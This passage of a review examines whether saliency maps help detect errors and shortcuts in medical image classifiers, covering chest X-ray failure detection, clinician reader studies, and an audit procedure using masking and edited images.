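The result was somewhat different for missed findings. Among findings that DenseNet-121 did not flag, enrichment had a failure-detection AUC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are well below 0.5, which means the maps were more concentrated on the chest when the classifier had missed a disease than when there was none. Most likely the classifier had found some evidence of the disease, but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures such near misses, so with the detector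 fitted at NIH, enrichment again added less than 0.011.

When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new sites, enrichment improved detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use them to retune the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

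### The reversal in Hanoi

Adding enrichment clearly did harm in only one case, DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi. At NIH, when two flags had the same margin and mirror-image agreement, the one with higher enrichment was slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with high enrichment were more likely to be correct, and adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUC from 0.669 to 0.646. Enrichment computed with LIME and SHAP also became more associated with correct flags between NIH and Hanoi, so Grad-CAM alone can't explain the change.

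Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi gave enrichment the positive weight it should have had there. The AUC then rose by 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024), so even the correct weight brought no clear benefit.

A doctor in Hanoi who had time to follow up only half of DenseNet-121's flags would do better to choose them by confidence than by enrichment. Of all the flags there, 56.6% were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, 64.8% of the flags chosen by enrichment were wrong, slightly more than the 63.6% of all flags.

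Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, shows how this could happen. DenseNet-121 flagged it on 195 X-rays in Hanoi, but only 58 X-rays there had it, so at least 137 of the flags (70%) were wrong. Infiltration flags also had low enrichment, with a median of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for enlarged hearts. Pooling flags like these with those for other findings makes low enrichment look like a sign of error, even if enrichment can't separate correct infiltration flags from wrong ones.

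The results for single findings support this explanation. Within a finding, the median failure-detection AUC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so there was little relation between enrichment and errors that could reverse. Across all sites, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for ViT-B/16. The margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23. But most of these groups were small, and the researchers added this analysis after the planned ones.

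Label quality may have contributed too. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags at NIH probably mark real disease that the labels missed. The maps for those flags would look like the maps for correct flags, which would push enrichment towards chance. Label errors of this kind can't explain the result at Stanford, where groups of radiologists had agreed on the labels and enrichment was still uninformative. But the Stanford set was small, with 480 flags from DenseNet-121.

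### Why a wrong prediction can have a plausible map

For networks like DenseNet-121, the map and the class score come from the same numbers. The last layer averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $H \times W$ positions, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kc}$ for class $c$, and adds a constant $b_c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A^k(u,v)$$

The class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so that each position keeps its own value:

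$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A^k(u,v)$$

Adding up the map over all positions therefore gives back the score:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The map divides the class score among the positions in the image, so it can't independently confirm or contradict the score. Grad-CAM on such a network gives the same map with negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect enrichment.

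A confident false positive has a high score, so its map must contain strong positive values somewhere. These values usually lie in the chest, because most things that resemble chest disease are there. For example, a blood vessel seen end-on can look like a small nodule. If it misleads the classifier, the map will highlight a small round spot in the lung, just as it would for a real nodule. In the study, fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags at any site had an enrichment below 1, and the median enrichments for correct and wrong flags were all between 1.55 and 1.67.

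The formula fixes the total of the map, but enrichment depends on how that total is spread over the image, so the formula doesn't make enrichment useless by definition. For flagged findings, enrichment was also almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.15. This rules out the explanation that enrichment failed because it repeated what the margin already showed, which might have been the case because *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) had found that overlap rose with confidence. The position of the saliency was new information, but it had little to do with whether the flag was correct. Results were much the same for ViT-B/16, to which the formula doesn't apply because the model doesn't end in this averaging step.

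Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map. A warning based on how much different saliency methods disagree, for instance, might work better. The whole chest is also a much coarser region than a lesion outline. Software can outline a mole quite precisely, so saliency outside the mole may be more suspicious than saliency spread over a chest, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't have radiologists read the maps, so it can't show whether they would notice errors that enrichment misses.

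### False positives on real abnormalities

Maps for wrong predictions can still look plausible when they are compared with a more precise region. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used boxes around individual findings instead of the whole chest. They took 15,000 images from VinDr-CXR, the collection that also supplied the Hanoi test images, and kept the boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks.

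Overlap was modest even on correct predictions. Precision-mass, the score closest to saliency coverage, was at most 0.153. In false positives where a network named one disease on an X-ray that showed another, saliency in the boxes exceeded the level expected by chance by 9.8%, a difference too consistent to be accidental. The networks had apparently used a real abnormality and given it the wrong name. A radiologist who checked only whether the map fell on something abnormal would have accepted these predictions.

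Zain and colleagues also sorted missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the saliency reached the finding, and "blind" ones, where it didn't. For Swin-B, a transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. We may learn little about the network from the heart result, because an enlarged heart is big and near the middle of the image, where a map can easily reach it by chance.

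These results show that good overlap doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but overlap could still help rank predictions if correct ones overlap more on average. The maps are also open to doubt, because DenseNet-121 narrowly failed the randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after the researchers randomised its weights. The researchers made maps only for each image's top predicted class, which excluded collapsed lungs, consolidation and atelectasis. Because this kind of audit needs boxes, it suits checking a classifier before a hospital starts using it, not checking a prediction when a doctor reads a new X-ray.

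A third study from 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* by Mamun and colleagues, examined saliency inside the lungs across groups of patients. According to Chapagai and colleagues, it found that this saliency stayed largely stable when a classifier was applied to outside data, while the classifier's confidence became a less accurate guide to how often it was right. A hospital that monitored only the saliency would have seen little sign of the problem.

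### Patterns that don't predict errors

An overlap score can fail to identify wrong predictions and still help an expert find a shortcut. A shortcut can even make low overlap a sign of a correct prediction. The melanoma network that Nauta and colleagues studied was right on 99.9% of the benign images with a coloured patch and on 53.7% of those without one. Suppose the saliency map falls on the patch whenever there is one, and on the lesion otherwise. The network is then almost never wrong on the low-overlap images, so using low overlap to flag errors on these benign images would give a failure-detection AUC of about 0.19, far worse than chance. A dermatologist looking through the low-overlap images would still quickly notice the patches.

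If patches later appeared beside melanomas, the same maps would accompany wrong predictions. This is another way the relation between overlap and correctness could reverse between hospitals. It is probably not what happened in Hanoi, since enrichment was close to chance within single findings at both hospitals.

Ranking individual decisions and finding shortcuts therefore need different tests. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment could do the first, and their classifiers had no known shortcut for an expert to find. Even so, DenseNet-121 produced nearly 20,000 flags at NIH, so the "fewer than 3%" with enrichment below 1 could amount to several hundred X-rays. A radiologist could check a sample of these for recurring objects, such as tags or cables, without knowing which flags were wrong.

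## How clinicians act on saliency maps

Even a faithful saliency map helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. Researchers measure a map's effect on doctors in several ways, and these measures don't always rise or fall together. Stated trust is how much doctors say they trust a classifier. Agreement is how often their diagnosis matches its prediction, and diagnostic accuracy is how often their diagnosis is correct.

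When there are only two possible diagnoses, a simple formula links agreement and accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct, $r$ the share of correct predictions that doctors accept, and $w$ the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Then

$$\text{agreement} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w \qquad \text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and doctors accept 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 72%. If saliency maps lead them to accept 84% of the correct predictions and 76% of the wrong ones, their agreement with the classifier rises from 76% to 82%, but their accuracy is still 72%. Doctors who follow the classifier more often, and say they trust it more, may therefore be no better at diagnosis. Warranted trust requires a larger gap between the rates at which doctors accept correct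 and wrong predictions.

### A biased model with obvious maps

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study for general readers. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

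The participants first assessed two patients without help, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with the help of predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unaided cases, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

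| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each participant made nine judgements with a biased model, three for each of three patients, so a drop of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. The heatmaps reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or not at all, but even the upper end of the interval is well below the 11.3 points that clinicians lost.

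The researchers had meant the faults to be easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the biased models' maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common in old people but isn't evidence of pneumonia. If clinicians had used the maps to tell good predictions from bad ones, the maps should have helped far more with the biased models than with the standard one, but the estimated benefit was 2.3 points with the biased models and 1.5 with the standard one.

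Most of the harm came from the biased models leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. This lowered specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Radiologists might have done better, since they know more about what each part of an X-ray can show. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and took the test as an online survey, whereas in a hospital they could have examined the patient or asked a colleague.

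The participants were also assessing patients, not deciding whether to keep the model. Three of the six predictions they saw came from a biased model, so they had little chance to notice the same fault recurring. The study is strong evidence that a map next to a single prediction doesn't protect clinicians from a biased model, but much weaker evidence about an expert who audits a model by looking through many of its maps.

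### Trust and accuracy in reader studies

In dermatology, explanations have raised clinicians' trust more clearly than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested 116 clinicians on distinguishing melanomas from benign moles, first unaided, then with a classifier's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Each explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined where the classifier had detected them. The designers avoided the usual coloured heatmap because the dermatologists they consulted said it obscured the lesion.

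The explanations raised clinicians' stated trust in the classifier by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, compared with predictions alone. Their accuracy rose by less than one point, from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could easily be chance. Clinicians also accepted more of the wrong predictions, 67.9% instead of 63.0%. That increase wasn't statistically significant either, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the experiment doesn't settle whether explanations cause over-reliance.

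The classifier was right on about 81% of its test images. Combined with the reported agreement rates, this implies that clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct predictions without explanations and 82% with them. By the formula, this gain would add about 1.5 points to the clinicians' accuracy, while the extra agreement with wrong predictions would subtract about 0.9. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the classifier did equally well on the images the clinicians saw.

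Clinicians' trust in the classifier depended much more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis than on the reasons it gave. On a scale from 1 to 10, their trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Telling them that the classifier was uncertain about a prediction made almost no difference, with trust averaging 6.96 for uncertain predictions and 6.95 for confident ones.

The experiment also tested whether clinicians trust a classifier more when its explanations match their own. When the clinician and classifier agreed on the diagnosis, the rank correlation between trust and the overlap in named features was only 0.087 (0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for benign moles). For benign moles, the classifier's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator" (a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma), which many clinicians didn't accept as a reason. The classifier had learned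 this explanation from the training annotations, where one dermatologist had chosen it for most of the benign moles. This annotator's choices may therefore have weakened the link between overlap and trust.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. The study tested 76 dermatologists with an improved classifier and displayed only the explanation in which it was most confident. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, so the gain is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

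Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that they looked harder at cases where they disagreed with the classifier. With predictions alone, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per case when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. This extra attention is useful if the classifier is wrong and the doctor is right, but a plausible wrong prediction may cause no disagreement and so get less attention. When the classifier was wrong, the study found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

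A study of neurosurgeons fits the same general pattern. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without help, then with predictions, and then with predictions and SmoothGrad maps.

| Participants | No help | Predictions | Predictions and explanations |
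|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, skin lesions | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Where researchers measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately, most of the gain came from the predictions. In all three studies, participants saw the explanations last, so part of the small further gain could be due to practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues think that memory of the images had little effect, because doctors are rather poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Jabbour and colleagues avoided the problem of order by comparing separate groups, but their participants weren't specialists in reading images.

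The same review covers a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM maps high ratings for trust and clarity. In the dermatology experiment, accuracy changed little when trust rose, so a hospital can't infer from such ratings that the maps would improve diagnosis.

### Judging the model or the map

Saliency maps can also make experts distrust a classifier that performs well. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, in MRI scans. It was 94.8% accurate in cross-validation, in which each part of the dataset is held out in turn for testing. Seven radiologists marked the diseased muscle on five scans, commented on the classifier's saliency maps, and rated their trust. Five said they distrusted the classifier, and the other two leaned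 towards distrust.

They commented mostly on where the saliency lay. One radiologist complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and others called the maps too generic. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. The overlap scores support these complaints. A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on the same scans, and on average only 30% of the saliency fell inside those outlines, ranging from 6% to 80% across scans.

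However, the problem may have been with the map rather than the classifier. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues ran a deletion test, blurring the most salient pixels first in one run and the least salient first in the other. They scored each map by the mean difference in the classifier's confidence between the two runs, which can range from −1 to 1 and should be well above zero for a faithful map. The average score was 0.002, which means that blurring the pixels marked as important affected the classifier's confidence about as much as blurring those marked as unimportant.

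The radiologists may therefore have rejected an accurate classifier because of maps that gave little information about it. Their distrust could still have been justified, because the researchers didn't test the classifier on outside data. It could have reached 94.8% accuracy within one collection by relying on a shortcut, and the maps couldn't show whether it did.

The wording of the trust question adds to the uncertainty. The paper describes it in one place as a question about trust in the classifier's explanations and in another as one about trust in the whole system. The answer options referred to "the model". A radiologist who thought the maps were useless but had no opinion about the diagnoses could reasonably have chosen "I distrust the model". Separate questions about the map and the classifier would have avoided this ambiguity, as would asking the radiologists to diagnose new scans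 with the classifier's help.

The seven radiologists also disagreed about where the disease was, so they could judge the same map very differently. On the scan with the best map, 80% of the saliency lay inside the senior radiologist's outline. The figure was 84% for one of the seven and below 3% for two others.

People's trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how they trained networks so that the maps became cleaner and more stable. The 65 participants in their study rated these maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But on one collection of photographs, the network trained this way classified 66.6% of images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network. The training does make a network harder to fool with deliberately altered images, but a user who chose between the networks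 by the look of their maps could easily pick the less accurate one.

Experts may interpret the same highlighted area differently. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung CT scans and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas but agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of them. This disagreement matters more than one about the edge of an outline, because a map that highlights a nodule and a map that highlights a vessel should lead to opposite judgements of the classifier.

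Three of the scans were false alarms, in which the classifier called a benign case malignant. Between 19 and 27 of the 36 radiologists labelled the highlighted areas in these scans as nodules. They also used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for the benign cases the classifier got right. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists can't rule out some false alarms from the location alone. The classifier probably picked out areas that do look suspicious, as in the false positives that Zain and colleagues studied. The maps may also have influenced the radiologists, who had learned that red meant a high probability of abnormality. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group that saw the scans without maps.

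### When maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported at least one benefit, 30% at least one harm and 70% at least one result with no effect. These percentages total more than 100 because a study can report different results for different experimental conditions or performance measures. They don't reflect the size of the effects, so they don't show that maps help on balance.

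Whether saliency maps helped depended most on the task. They helped people judge the classifier, for example by finding a bias or predicting its mistakes, mostly when the classifier was wrong, but they helped people classify the image themselves only when it was right. A doctor making a diagnosis is classifying the image, but needs protection when the classifier is wrong.

In a 2019 medical study included in the review, Sayres and colleagues found that maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but less accurate when it was absent, because they diagnosed disease in some normal images. Rescaling may contribute to these false positives, since it gives nearly every map a bright region, and a doctor who looks closely there may find something that seems abnormal.

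Such an effect can be serious in a clinic even if it doesn't show up in a study. Suppose that maps raise the share of melanomas that doctors recognise from 80% to 85%, but lower the share of benign moles they correctly identify from 90% to 85%. In a test with equal numbers of each, like the one Chanda and colleagues used, accuracy stays at 85%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have melanoma, doctors would find five more melanomas but raise 45 more false alarms. A clinic might accept that trade, but should know about it before adding the maps.

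Müller also found that better-looking maps aren't necessarily safer. In one study, maps that highlighted sensible areas led people to agree with the classifier whether or not it was right. In another, maps made people agree more with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. High overlap can therefore make a wrong prediction more persuasive. This is a particular danger with chest X-rays, where Chapagai and colleagues found that wrong predictions usually had plausible maps too.

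The review contains little evidence about doctors, because only 8.8% of the studies used experts in the subject of the images and at least 62% used laypeople. A layperson who can't tell two bird species apart may follow a map because they have no other basis for choosing, whereas a dermatologist can judge the lesion independently. However, expertise doesn't reliably make maps useful. In the studies of experts, maps usually didn't improve the classification of medical images compared with having no map.

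### False reassurance and the case for audits

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations such as saliency maps give false reassurance about individual patients. They recommend that hospitals rely on thorough internal and external validation instead. The introduction to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes how this false reassurance could arise, drawing on work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma and the map highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds an irregular border and assumes that the classifier used it. But the map shows only the location, and the classifier may have used the colour of that area or a pen mark that crosses it.

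This is a form of confirmation bias, and it makes the map least useful when the prediction is plausible but wrong. In the dermatology experiment, the researchers agreed that validation matters but thought that doctors also need to know which feature the classifier found, so their explanations named features as well as outlining them. Trust rose in that experiment without a significant gain in accuracy. The 2025 result is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong predictions.

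Jabbour and colleagues' results support Ghassemi's position on individual patients, since clinicians continued to follow biased predictions even when the maps highlighted irrelevant areas. But external validation can also fail to expose a shortcut that works at several hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues warned for COVID-19 classifiers. Finding such a shortcut requires looking for it directly, and a saliency map can suggest where to start.

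Müller found that saliency maps helped most consistently in tasks where people looked for faults in a classifier. Professional developers reported that the maps helped them notice when a classifier used unreasonable parts of an image and think of explanations they could test. But some developers stopped searching after they found one apparent fault in a few examples, which left them unsure how common it was and whether there were others.

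The other argument in favour of maps is that people can learn from the model. In the studies that Müller reviewed, learners who saw maps while practising difficult distinctions, such as those between similar species, did better on a later test. These learners were novices studying categories that experts already knew. The studies don't test whether a dermatologist could learn a new sign of melanoma from a map. Training a classifier to give human-like explanations may even make such learning harder, because the classifier can lose patterns that people haven't noticed, as the designers of the dermatology experiment acknowledge.

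One position mainly concerns decisions about a patient and the other decisions about a model, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jabbour herself recommends careful validation to identify biased models before hospitals use them. An expert validating a model can compare maps across patients and ask for further tests, which a doctor with one patient and one map can't easily do.

### Few tests with sorted cases

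Nearly all the clinical experiments showed doctors maps for one patient at a time and asked for a diagnosis. They didn't provide overlap scores or group the cases by overlap and correctness, as Shared Interest does. The myopathy study came closest to comparing maps with expert annotations, since its radiologists drew their own before judging the maps. But it had only five scans, and the researchers used the overlap scores for their analysis, not as a tool for the radiologists.

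Direct evidence that sorting cases by overlap helps a medical expert judge a model comes mainly from the one dermatologist who rejected a melanoma classifier. The 200 people who judged dog-breed classifiers for Adebayo and colleagues were not medical experts, and their cases weren't sorted by overlap. Müller's review offers some indirect support. In studies that taught people to tell similar categories apart, systems that combined maps with carefully chosen examples mostly did better than maps alone. Choosing examples to teach people differs from finding faults in a classifier, so this result is only a reason to expect that selection matters.

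A proper test of sorting would have to include sound classifiers as well as flawed ones, because showing experts the most suspicious cases could lead them to reject both. Suppose that experts who see random cases reject 50% of flawed classifiers and 20% of sound ones, while experts who see sorted cases reject 80% and 60%. Sorting would catch more flawed classifiers, but the gap between the two rejection rates would shrink from 30 points to 20. In a study with only flawed classifiers, the rise from 50% to 80% would look like a success, and the tripling of wrongly rejected sound classifiers would go undetected.

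## From a suspicious pattern to a decision about the model

When an expert finds a suspicious pattern in the saliency maps, someone still has to check whether the classifier depends on it and, if so, decide whether that is bad enough to stop using the classifier. The expert can judge which evidence is valid but usually needs an engineer to edit images and rerun the classifier. They can share the work in the audit below. Its steps come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

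| Step | Input | Output | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the valid evidence | The diagnosis and the intended use | A written list of valid, invalid and doubtful features | The expert has nothing to add |
| 2. Annotate a sample | Random images from each hospital, device and type of outcome | Outlines, and a note of any visible artifacts | The sample is large enough to reveal the lowest rate of shortcut use that would matter |
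| 3. Score and sort | Outlines, predictions, and maps from a method that passed a faithfulness test on this classifier | Images grouped by overlap and correctness | The expert has seen the lowest-scoring images and a random share of the others |
| 4. Name the suspect | The suspicious images | A claim that an experiment could refute | Every recurring object has a claim or a reason to dismiss it |
| 5. Intervene | The claim, and pairs of edited images | The change in predictions, compared with a control edit | The effect is clearly above or below a limit set in advance |
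| 6. Measure performance | Labelled images with and without the artifact, and images from an outside site | Sensitivity and specificity for each group | Each group gives a useful estimate, or the team records that it can't |
| 7. Decide | All results, and the cost of each kind of error | Use, restrict, retrain or reject | Someone takes responsibility and sets a date for the next audit |

If no saliency method passes the faithfulness test, the team can skip step 3 and test the artifacts noted in steps 1 and 2.

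### Writing things down before seeing a map

The list of valid evidence comes first because people easily find reasons for whatever a map highlights. The dermatologist who reviewed the melanoma classifier suggested that it might be detecting subtle changes in the skin around a lesion. That may be true, but the judgement would have depended less on the maps if the team had decided beforehand how much surrounding skin counts as evidence. The team should also agree in advance on how large an effect it would tolerate, because an engineer who has spent a year on a classifier may otherwise decide that 8% is small.

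An engineer can test the claim that a ruler beside a benign mole raises the estimated probability of melanoma, because it specifies which images to edit and what change to expect, whereas "the model looks at the background" is too vague to test.

Artifacts that tend to occur together need separate claims, because an expert can easily blame the wrong one. *ICON decomposition* tested its auditing method on a network that had learned to use a microscope-lens outline and whose training images contained no timestamps. In the audit images, timestamps accompanied the outlines more and more often, up to a correlation of 0.95, so an expert looking only at which images produced odd results could have suspected either artifact. The importance the method assigned to timestamps stayed near zero.

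### Adding or removing the artifact

To test whether an artifact can change a prediction, the engineer adds it to images that lack it, preferably images of the class it is not supposed to indicate. Each image also needs a control version, with a neutral object of the same size in the same place. If $f$ is the estimated probability of the class that the artifact is supposed to indicate, the average effect over $n$ images is

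$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i^{\text{artifact}}) - f(x_i^{\text{control}})\Big]$$

The team should report this average as well as the number of changed predictions, since an artifact can raise many probabilities without pushing them over the threshold.

In an invented example, an engineer pastes a ruler into 200 photographs of benign moles that the classifier had classified correctly. The prediction changes to melanoma in 36 of them (18%). Pasting a plain grey strip in the same place changes the prediction in 6 (3%). About 15 of the 18 percentage points are due to the ruler itself, and the other 3 to the presence of any object. If none of 100 pasted rulers had changed a prediction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

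Removing the artifact tests whether existing predictions depend on it, but can give quite different results from adding it to images that lack it. In the network that Nauta and colleagues studied, pasting coloured patches beside melanomas had a much larger effect than painting over the patches beside benign moles. A small effect from removal therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores the artifact.

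Pasting a ruler into an image is easy, but changing the view of an X-ray or removing a chest tube takes software that generates images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that the result may then reflect what the generator learned about realistic images, or a quirk of the search for an edit, instead of the classifier. Its own method uses no image generator and edits only the parts that the classifier has already used as evidence. *RoentMod* (2025), which also edits chest X-rays to find shortcuts, criticises an earlier text-guided method for adding unrequested content (hallucinations) and for not being evaluated by radiologists. An expert should therefore check a sample of the edited images before anyone interprets the predictions.

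### Hiding the annotated region or showing only that region

When nobody suspects a specific feature, the engineer can measure how well the classifier works with the whole annotated region hidden, and then with only that region visible.

| Region hidden | Only the region shown | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Works well | The classifier uses the region, though perhaps a shortcut inside it |
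| Works well | Near chance | The classifier relies on the surroundings |
| Works well | Works well | Either part is enough |
| Near chance | Near chance | The classifier needs both parts, or fails on any edited image |

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They made five versions of the images: the full X-ray, the X-ray without the lungs, the lungs alone, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline, one hiding the rectangle and the other showing only what was inside it. They trained a network on each version and tested it on all five.

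Networks trained and tested without the lungs did surprisingly well. The AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia, even when the images for pneumonia showed nothing inside the rectangle. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the surroundings contained more information than those three facts.

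These results show that the information was available, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. The relevant evidence for that comes from the networks trained on full X-rays. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, their performance on effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis was near or below chance.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, because the heart stays visible when the exact outline of the lungs is hidden, and fluid that collects outside the outline may too. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. When the researchers enlarged the hidden area step by step, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole X-ray was covered. SHAP maps also showed that a network trained on full images used pacemakers as well as the heart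 itself to recognise an enlarged heart.

The researchers asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. This suggests that the networks used something doctors don't, but the evidence is weak because there was only one reader, who had practised on ten images and found even some full X-rays hard to read without knowing the view.

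Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They used 1,345 photographs of the retina. Each AUC below is for a network trained and tested on the same version of the photographs.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
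| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the proportions inside the disc, and its overall size is not a sign of the disease. The researchers took the network trained on the disc alone and enlarged the visible area in the images of one class only. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0, so the network was apparently using the size of the opening in the mask. An overlap score would have counted this as a success, and the drop in performance without the disc would also be expected of a sound classifier. The black surround makes size unusually easy to detect, so a network trained on full photographs may not rely on it.

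### How masking can mislead

The outline of a mask can carry information, as the glaucoma result shows. A lung-shaped mask still shows the shape of the lungs. A rectangle fitted to the lungs hides their shape but not their size, and a rectangle of the same size in every image would hide both.

Masked images are also unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and its performance may drop for that reason alone. This complicates another result in *Mask of truth*. Networks trained without the lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on X-rays from the NIH. Their shortcuts may not have worked at another institution, but the NIH images were also full X-rays, so the networks faced an unfamiliar kind of image as well as an unfamiliar hospital. Networks trained only on the lungs also did poorly there.

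The usual remedy is a control mask of the same size elsewhere in the image, but its position matters. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tried two positions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Covering a far corner of the X-ray changed 3.0% of the model Gemma-4-26B's correct answers. Covering a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the diseased area on the other side, changed 9.6%. A corner is too easy a control because it rarely contains anything relevant, while the mirrored position can be too strict because some diseases affect both lungs.

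### Models that may not need the image

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether vision-language models use the X-ray at all when they answer questions such as "Is pneumonia present?" They kept the question and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who either had or didn't have the finding. A model that uses the image should change its answer when the finding differs and mostly keep it when the finding is the same. In 452 cases where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, they also covered either the boxed area or an equal area elsewhere. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

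| Model | X-ray with the opposite label | X-ray with the same label | Box covered | Equal area of the chest covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
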